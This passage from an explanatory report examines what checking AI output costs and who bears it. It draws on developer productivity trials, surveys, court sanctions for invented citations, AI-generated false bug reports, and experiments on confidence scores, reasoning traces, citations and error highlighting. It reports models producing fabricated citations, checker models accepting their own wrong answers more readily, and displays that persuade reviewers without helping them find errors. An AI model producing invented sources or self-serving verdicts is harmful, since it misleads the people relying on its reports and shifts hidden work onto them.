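Both arguments are weakest for answers that are much easier to check than to produce. The blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests can make a task easier to check, since every later check is then quick.

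Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that, for work companies buy, an AI tool can pay for itself even if a person reviews everything it produces, provided checking is much cheaper than producing, as when the tool copies fixed fields from a document. It doesn't pay for itself when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. The blog post also proposes that AI will learn to solve any solvable task that is easy to verify, because developers can train models on automatic checks. If so, errors will disappear fastest where they were easiest to find, and the remaining ones will increasingly be in work such as essays and strategy, where checking is least likely to be much cheaper than producing.

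Checking a random sample takes less time than checking everything, but it lets more errors through. In the example with the stronger model, a reviewer who checks 100 of the 1,000 answers spends about 8 hours instead of 83. The sample contains only about two of the 20 errors, so around 19 get through, compared with 8 under full review. Sampling can replace full review when the aim is to decide whether a batch is good enough and a few errors are tolerable, but it doesn't protect a patient or client whose answer nobody checked.

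Showing that a model is accurate enough to leave unchecked also takes more samples than people might expect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, an auditor has to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors. That assumes the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, finding none in 352 answers shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

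Reviewers can do better than random sampling if they have some indication of which answers are doubtful. Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of financial document work, with a tolerance of 1% for errors left after review. When the models cited sources and stated their confidence, a person needed to review 49% of the output instead of all of it. The remaining errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

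Many uses need little or no checking because a mistake does little damage. With the stronger model, even a ten-second glance that catches a tenth of the errors is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes more than 83 minutes, which is unlikely for a list of gift ideas. However, the average loss can be misleading when a few errors waste far more time than the rest. If 97% of missed errors waste ten minutes and 3% waste 100 hours, the average is 190 minutes, and the rare errors account for 95% of it. Someone who has seen only ten-minute errors will think checking isn't worthwhile.

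Cheap models can also take over some of the checking. Suppose a model reads all 1,000 answers from the stronger model, detects half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right answers. It passes 59 answers to a person, 10 of them wrong. If the person spends 15 minutes on each and judges them all correctly, they catch 10 errors in 15 hours, whereas checking everything by hand caught 12 in 83 hours.

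OpenAI's automatic code reviewer shows that this can work in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it found many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because a person has to investigate every comment it makes. Programmers revised their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Its detection rate also dropped faster on AI-written code when it had less computation.

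The saving depends on the checker not making the same mistakes as the generator. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. *LLM’s Verification Problem* points out that when checking is nearly as hard as solving, it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds. A cheap model is most useful as a checker when it can run tests or compare the answer with a source.

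## What checking costs in practice, and who pays

Few people record how long they spend checking an AI's work, so in a real office most terms in the cost formula are guesses. The best measurements come from programming, where researchers can time a task, record the screen and see whether a project's maintainers accept the result.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR paid 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects $150 an hour. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had worked on them for five years.

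It would be easy to imagine one group of developers with AI and another without, but every developer worked both ways:

1. The developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
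3. The developer did the task and submitted the code. Another developer usually reviewed it, and the first one made any changes the reviewer asked for.
4. The developer reported the time they had spent before and after that review.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% adjusts for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%.

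The team labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 74 usable recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to its code.

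Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. At the trial's average slowdown of 19%, it takes 119 minutes with AI, including about 11 spent reviewing and cleaning up output. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108, so reviewing can't explain the whole slowdown. The 19% combines the time spent on checking, prompting and waiting with the time saved on writing code, so it doesn't measure how long checking takes.

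The trial counted the time developers spent on their own checking and on repairs after review, but not the time colleagues spent reviewing the code. There was little sign that AI had shifted work to those colleagues. The quality of the submitted code and the time developers spent on changes after review both looked similar with and without AI.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found supporting evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Several of these would not apply to someone starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains in that case. The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. But they thought AI had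 helped, so if that belief biased their timings, it should have made the slowdown look smaller.

### Whether the slowdown persists

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that edit files and run programs by themselves. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
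|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, in the later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, in the later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, which does not match METR's figures. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

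METR considers its new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join the study because of this. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed some of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

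The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and quoting it as the effect of AI on programmers today would be a mistake. The follow-up doesn't give a replacement figure, and models have improved a good deal since.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that nobody badly needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between developers' estimates and measured results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Most people METR emailed did not respond, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR (2026)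 also used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate time savings, which ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The analysis treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

Some recent results are still disappointing, though. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on a two-day trial in which developers at a robotics company used an AI agent on tasks like their usual work. With the agent, they did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce code that worked better. The agent did worst on the tasks most like those in the researchers' earlier, tidier tests, although the researchers had expected it to do best on them. Many of the developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed on the second day, so the results are probably due in part to developers still learning the tool.

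### Did the trials that found gains count checking?

Office work has produced some of the largest measured gains from AI. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals wrote short documents such as press releases and reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders gave their work higher marks. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises this experiment and a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The agents were 14% to 15% more productive with AI, and novices were 34% more productive.

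Both studies included the time workers spent checking, but only as much checking as they chose to do. Noy and Zhang timed the whole task up to submission. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the problems each agent resolved per hour, including the time spent deciding whether to use a suggestion. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, about two-thirds of the participants who used ChatGPT submitted its first output without editing it. The tasks didn't depend on precise facts, and nobody had to act on the press releases afterwards. A participant who finished quickly may have judged correctly that the text was fine, or may have skipped checking that a real reader would then have had to do.

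The programming studies that found gains have a similar gap. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The task came with automatic tests that the developers could see, and such a server is likely to resemble many examples in a model's training data. Other studies of developers in their real jobs found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they measured output as lines of code, changes saved or changes submitted. AI can raise all of these by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Someone else also has to review each extra submission.

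| Study | Result with AI | Author's own checking | Other people's checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time | Counted | Repairs after review counted, reviewer's time not |
| Peng and colleagues | 56% faster | Counted | None, automatic tests decided |
| Noy and Zhang | About 40% less time | Counted | Not counted |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 14% to 15% more productive | Counted | Not counted |

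These results are consistent with each other. The developers in METR's first trial were experts in code they had helped write, and a mistake would have reached a widely used product. In customer support, people new to the job gained the most. Novices benefit more from starting with a decent draft, but they are also less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

### "Almost right, but not quite"

The most quoted figure on frustration with nearly correct AI answers comes from the annual user survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Published accounts of the 2025 survey disagree, partly because the company's own pages do. Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) says that 45% of respondents named "almost right" solutions as a frustration and that 66% spend more time fixing them. According to *Developers Lean on AI More,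 But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026), the survey's results page gives the figures the other way round, with 66% choosing "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% saying that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Stack Overflow's press release (2025) also attaches the 45% to debugging, so the blog post appears to have mixed up the two answers.

Neither number measures a cost. The 66% is the share of developers who have run into the problem, not the share of AI answers that are almost right. A developer who ran into it once counts the same as one who runs into it every hour.

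The figures on trust are harder to reconcile. On the 2025 results page, 33% of developers trust the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrust it. The blog post puts trust at 29%, and the 2026 edition gives the 2025 figure as 31%. All three are minorities, so the conclusion is much the same whichever figure is used. The comparison with 2024 is less reliable because a new neutral option in 2025 shifted some of the answers, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

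Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) then announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output. This is not a jump from 31%, since the question had changed again. The new total adds up four answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
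| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who trusts AI only with unimportant work could easily have chosen "distrust" a year earlier. The 48% is more interesting because it suggests that many developers decide what to give an AI partly by how easily they can check its work. Their habits are consistent with this. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

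The people who answer these surveys are not typical of programmers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey from Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow, whose business is answers from people, also has some interest in reporting that programmers don't trust AI.

### Colleagues who receive unchecked work

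When someone skips a check, the next person may have to spend the time instead. In 2025 BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the recipient get the job done. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. From these estimates and people's salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee, and about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

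BetterUp sells coaching to employers, and its estimate is based entirely on what recipients remember and guess. They may have blamed AI for bad work that a colleague wrote without it. The $9 million leaves out the time senders saved, so it isn't a net loss. If a sender saves three hours on a report and the recipient loses two, the company gains an hour, though the recipient has good reason to be angry.

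Software companies have more direct records of what happens to reviewers. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time changes spent in review, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. This is worrying, but percentages with different starting points are a poor guide to hours. If AI cuts 30 hours of coding by a fifth and doubles two hours of reviewing, the developer saves six hours and spends only two more on review. Changes can also wait in a queue for days before anyone reads them, so a longer review is not necessarily more work.

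A survey by Atlassian, which also sells software to development teams, had similar results. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. It seems unlikely that actual savings fell so steeply while the tools were improving. Developers may have got used to AI and stopped comparing it with working by hand, or different people may have answered the survey. The result about leaders is more plausible, since unfinished problems tend to be passed up to them.

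### Courts

A lawyer who files an invented citation makes the opposing side and the judge look for a case that doesn't exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, a lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to look them up.

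Wilner ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100, most of it to cover the other side's share of his fees. This is one of the few cases where someone has put a price on the checking others had to do. It also shows how responsibility can be lost when work passes between colleagues. The lawyer who made the outline knew that AI had helped write it, but the people who received it did not.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material. It held about 500 decisions in late 2025 and passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026. The count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and it grows as more lawyers use AI and judges become more alert, even if each tool produces fewer false citations. Sanctions shift some of the burden back to the person who skipped the check, but only after somebody else has done the checking.

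### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software have no such power over strangers who send them false reports. Curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

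That makes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours per real flaw reported. At 5%, it spends 30 to 240 hours. AI was not responsible for the whole decline, since people also sent plenty of bad reports that did not look machine-written. The reports took a long time to check because they were plausible. The team can dismiss a vague complaint in a minute, but someone has to read the code to check a detailed account of a memory error in a named function.

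Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in reports just in case they earned money. By then, people had also begun to produce good reports with AI. In the autumn of 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI-assisted tools to find a long list of real problems in curl, and the team fixed dozens of them. By April 2026, Stenberg said he was seeing less slop but a flood of reports, many of them very good, that took up hours of his day.

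The improvement made curl safer for its users, but it did not save Stenberg any time. He now spends the time he used to spend finding out that reports were false on confirming and fixing real flaws, which is more useful.

### Academic publishing

Reviewers of academic papers are usually unpaid, and they seldom look up every reference. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found about 100 invented citations in 51 of them. Several expert reviewers had read each paper.

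GPTZero has a product to sell, but others can look up the citations, so this is better evidence than most vendors' claims. About 1% of the scanned papers were affected, and the organisers fairly pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. But it does suggest that the authors failed to check at least one thing, and a reader can't tell whether it was the only one. The extra work falls on whoever next tries to find the source, perhaps years later.

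### Tiredness

Measuring time does not capture Feigh's other two burdens, mental effort and loss of motivation. The best-known figures on effort come from the Boston Consulting Group's 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% reported "AI brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or supervising AI beyond what they could comfortably handle. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose use required little. Workers who used AI to get rid of routine tasks reported less burnout.

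This is weak evidence that supervising AI causes the tiredness. The consultancy advises companies on adopting AI, relied on workers' descriptions of their own condition, and surveyed them only once. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired. The researchers also described the condition to respondents and asked whether they recognised it, which tends to make people say yes. The contrast between overseeing AI and handing routine work to it is still believable, because it is what one would expect from older research on monitoring machines.

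### No general "verification tax"

The results so far make it doubtful that checking takes a fixed percentage of whatever AI saves, although the term "verification tax" implies that it does, and nobody has measured such a rate. The same ten developers may have gone from slower to faster with AI within a year, and novices in customer support gained more than twice as much as the average agent.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives the broadest picture of ordinary work. Its sampling is stronger than that of the vendors' surveys, because the polling company Ipsos recruited its panel by sampling addresses rather than relying on volunteers. In July 2026, 1,106 employed adults answered questions about ten common tasks. They said that 37% of tasks took less time when AI did part of the work, and 53% when AI did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted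 tasks took longer than before. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

We can't work out how long checking takes even from these figures. A task may take longer because the worker is now doing more of it or doing it better. Someone who leaves an AI answer unedited may have spent an hour checking it, or may not have checked it at all. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

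To measure the cost properly, researchers would have to follow pieces of work from the first prompt to the last person who relies on them. They would have to time everyone who checked or repaired the work, add the harm from errors that got through, and compare the total with the same work done without AI. The METR trials and the office studies cover the first person to handle the work, while the curl and court cases show what can happen to people who receive it later.

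## What an interface can show to help the person checking

An interface can show a warning, a confidence score, an explanation or a list of sources beside an AI's answer. Any of these might help people pick out the wrong answers, but they might also just make people more likely to accept every answer or to doubt every answer. Many studies of these aids measure only how much people trust the AI, which doesn't distinguish between these effects.

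### Ten ways to present a fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ten displays on the same task. Online workers read a sentence from a reply by Google's chatbot and rated whether it was accurate. One group did this with no AI help. The other nine saw some or all of the output of an AI assistant, which worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
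2. It searched the web for information about each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations as evidence.
4. It explained what the evidence implied about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. The table covers the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Each group had about 72 people.

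| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 |
| Those plus explanation and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. For d′, disagreeing with a wrong verdict counts as a detection and disagreeing with a correct verdict counts as a false alarm, even if the rater never saw the verdict.

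Raters who saw the explanation and verdicts agreed with the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong. Their false-alarm rate fell from 29% to 14%, but the share of errors they caught also fell, from 61.5% to about 45%, so they were hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence had fewer false alarms without missing more errors. They caught 64.0% of errors, but the increase from 61.5% could easily be chance.

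Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and raters who saw no verdict had to interpret the quotations themselves. Raters took the longest when they were given search results without selected quotations, and their overall accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as with no assistant.

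The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it may look from the table. Raters did better with evidence than with no assistant, but its overall lead over the explanation and verdicts could be due to chance. The team later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1%, and the evidence no longer made a reliable difference. Showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

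Paying raters more for accuracy did not solve the problem. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw explanations and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants caught twice as many errors when they received both a reward and immediate feedback, so the feedback may have mattered more than the reward in that study.

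### Warnings and stated confidence

Everyone who saw the assistant's output also saw warnings about it. The tutorial explained that the assistant made mistakes, and a notice above each fact-check said the fact-check could be misleading. These warnings weren't enough to prevent overreliance. They may have reduced it, but there was no group that saw the output without warnings to compare against.

A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers. It can make people more suspicious, but it can't help them tell the two apart unless it leads them to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested something similar on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw Google's own description of how its AI search works, including its advantages and drawbacks. On average, this had no effect on their trust in the results. People who had never used generative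 AI trusted the results more after reading it, perhaps because the text also said that web results reduce hallucinations.

A confidence score should be more useful because it can differ between right and wrong answers, but people don't necessarily use it well. In the fact-checking experiment, the assistant's confidence on the 280 sentences was never above 62%, and the display called even 65% "low". Raters who saw an overall verdict with its confidence still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

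Li and Aral also highlighted parts of AI search results according to how certain the model was, with orange for low certainty and green for high. Highlighting lowered trust, and orange alone lowered it more than orange and green together. They write in their abstract that showing confidence reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but the experiment does not fully support this because no participant saw green highlighting alone. Participants rated how credible the text seemed, but the experiment did not test whether they could find errors in it.

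SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues that measured how often people caught an AI's mistakes. They caught 37.5% when they saw the AI's estimated chance of being right, and 16.2% when they saw an explanation. The differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .055), so the result is not strong evidence for replacing explanations with numbers. The researchers first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", then removed the word "persuasion" in an August 2026 revision and concluded that no single kind of support always works.

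### Explanations and visible reasoning

An explanation could help a reviewer by exposing the faulty step, but in the study Feigh cites, explanations did this only on easy questions. This is probably because people can spot a bad step only if they understand what a good one would look like. Someone who knows how to solve the disease test problem will see what is wrong with "90%, since the test detects 90% of cases", but everyone else will take it as a reason to believe the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that in earlier experiments, explanations of hard tasks were often as difficult to understand as the tasks themselves.

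Many current models also show some of the reasoning they write before answering. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how this affected 752 people acting as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had the same information about the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

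| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The AI's reasoning contained no information about personality fit, yet participants who saw it agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often, even though they knew this information was missing. They also gained less from their extra knowledge, partly because seeing the reasoning had already raised their accuracy slightly in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible. This is a clear example of reasoning that persuades people without helping them check, though the effect is modest and the researchers invented the formula that determined who should be hired.

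Unedited reasoning can also be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated the unedited reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations of it. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that such reasoning was long and repetitive, and they had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To check a step, some searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

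*Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), reports that people who saw the full reasoning of a particularly wordy open model did worse than those who saw only its answer. Participants greatly overestimated how well they had done, whatever form the reasoning took.

People may not look for flaws if they like the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors. This is a correlation, and it could partly arise because people who overlook an error have more reason to agree. Either way, showing the model's reasoning does little to protect a reviewer who already expects a certain answer.

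### Citations

A citation gives a reviewer a source to check, but it can make an answer look reliable even if nobody opens it. Li and Aral showed some participants AI search results with references, which were randomly either valid or invalid, with invented or broken links among the invalid ones. Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was clear for only three of the nine topics, including government policies on inflation but not gun control, vaccines or climate change.

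*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a commercial chatbot. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Even random citations increased trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, since people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

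These experiments measured trust, so they don't show how many errors a reviewer with citations would miss. Participants trusted answers with invalid references no less than answers with valid ones, partly because they could form an opinion without opening the references. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references did click more and spend longer on the results, so the links encouraged some checking.

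Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT and found that they were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. A small study of this kind can't establish how large the benefit is, but the finding fits with the fact-checking experiment, in which the useful display showed quotations from the sources so that raters could read them without opening a link.

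### Highlighting likely errors and omissions

An interface can also point to the passages that most need checking. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes how researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested this on 140 of Accenture's research staff. The participants had 70 hours to write summaries of two companies using text from ChatGPT, and they could consult any source.

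MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment with three kinds of highlighting. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the answer listed what the prompt had mentioned but the answer had left out. Purple marked text that matched the prompt and other sources, so was probably right. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw none.

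| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | No significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | No significant difference | 61% |

The control group missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. The improvement was much larger for omissions, probably because a list of missing items saves the reader from rereading the prompt to work out what the answer should have contained.

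If a summary takes an hour without highlighting, the full version would add about 26 minutes in the first task and 37 in the second. The purple marks seem to have added most of that time without helping people find more omissions. Leaving them out looks like an easy improvement, although finding no significant difference in time doesn't rule out a real one, especially with fewer than 50 people per group.

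The study also tested an unusually good highlighter. The tool was hypothetical, and the researchers marked the text using both algorithms and human judgement. A real tool would miss some errors and flag some correct statements, and people might treat unmarked passages as safe. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have tested whether people do this, but the article gives no separate results for those errors. It also doesn't report how often participants removed correct text.

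Even with the highlighting, the submitted summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. The MIT researcher Gosline, quoted in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, takes these similar answers as a sign of overconfidence. They could equally mean that the tool helped people find errors in these two texts without making them better at recognising errors elsewhere.

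### Prompts to verify and forced pauses

The simplest way to encourage checking is to ask for it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use a chatbot that gave them misinformation. They varied how conversational the chatbot was and whether it gave no prompt to verify, a cue, a required verification step or an optional one. A more conversational style raised trust. Acting on the prompt lowered the credibility of what the chatbot had said.

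That was the right response, because the information was false. But the experiment does not show that verification prompts help people distinguish true answers from false ones. To test that, the researchers would have to give some participants correct information and see whether it lost credibility too. People who chose to verify may also have been more doubtful to begin with.

Another approach, which MIDAS's guide also recommends, is to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of forced effort reduced overreliance. But in the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning still swayed participants even though they all decided independently first and had to wait five seconds before each decision. No group skipped these steps, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

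### Declining to answer

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz could always decline to answer, but almost nobody did after seeing the AI's wrong answer. An "I don't know" button for the user is therefore a weak safeguard. Having the AI itself decline would probably help more, because the user would then have no wrong answer to adopt.

In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' quiz experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 92% of the questions wrong with the AI's advice and 38% wrong without it. If people whose AI declines to answer behave like people who have no AI, declining would have prevented more than half of the wrong answers. This is a rough estimate for the case most favourable to declining, since the AI was almost always wrong.

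A chatbot that declines to answer also withholds some right answers, so it has to decline selectively. The break-even point in Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment implies that the chatbot should have declined only the puzzles on which its chance of being right was below about 36%. The threshold should be higher where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a drug dose. To decline selectively, the model also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

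### Teaching people where a model fails

Instead of adding an aid to each answer, an organisation could teach people which questions a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group of questions is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

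error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. On the questions about statistics, it gets 20 wrong and 40 right. The coverage is 20/100, or 20%, and the error ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. High coverage means that the lesson applies to many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio means that a warning about the group will often be justified. A group can have high coverage but a low error ratio. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, but the models got 83% of the questions about images right, an error ratio of about 0.2.

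In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5, but the accuracy of people working with the model did not improve. To find out why, Stringham and colleagues used the same lessons with a different test. Twenty participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, avoid it or were unsure. They then had the lessons and went through the questions again.

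Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. No group repeated the questions without the lessons, so practice may explain some of the gain. Some lessons made predictions worse. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the lessons' descriptions to questions that those descriptions didn't fit.

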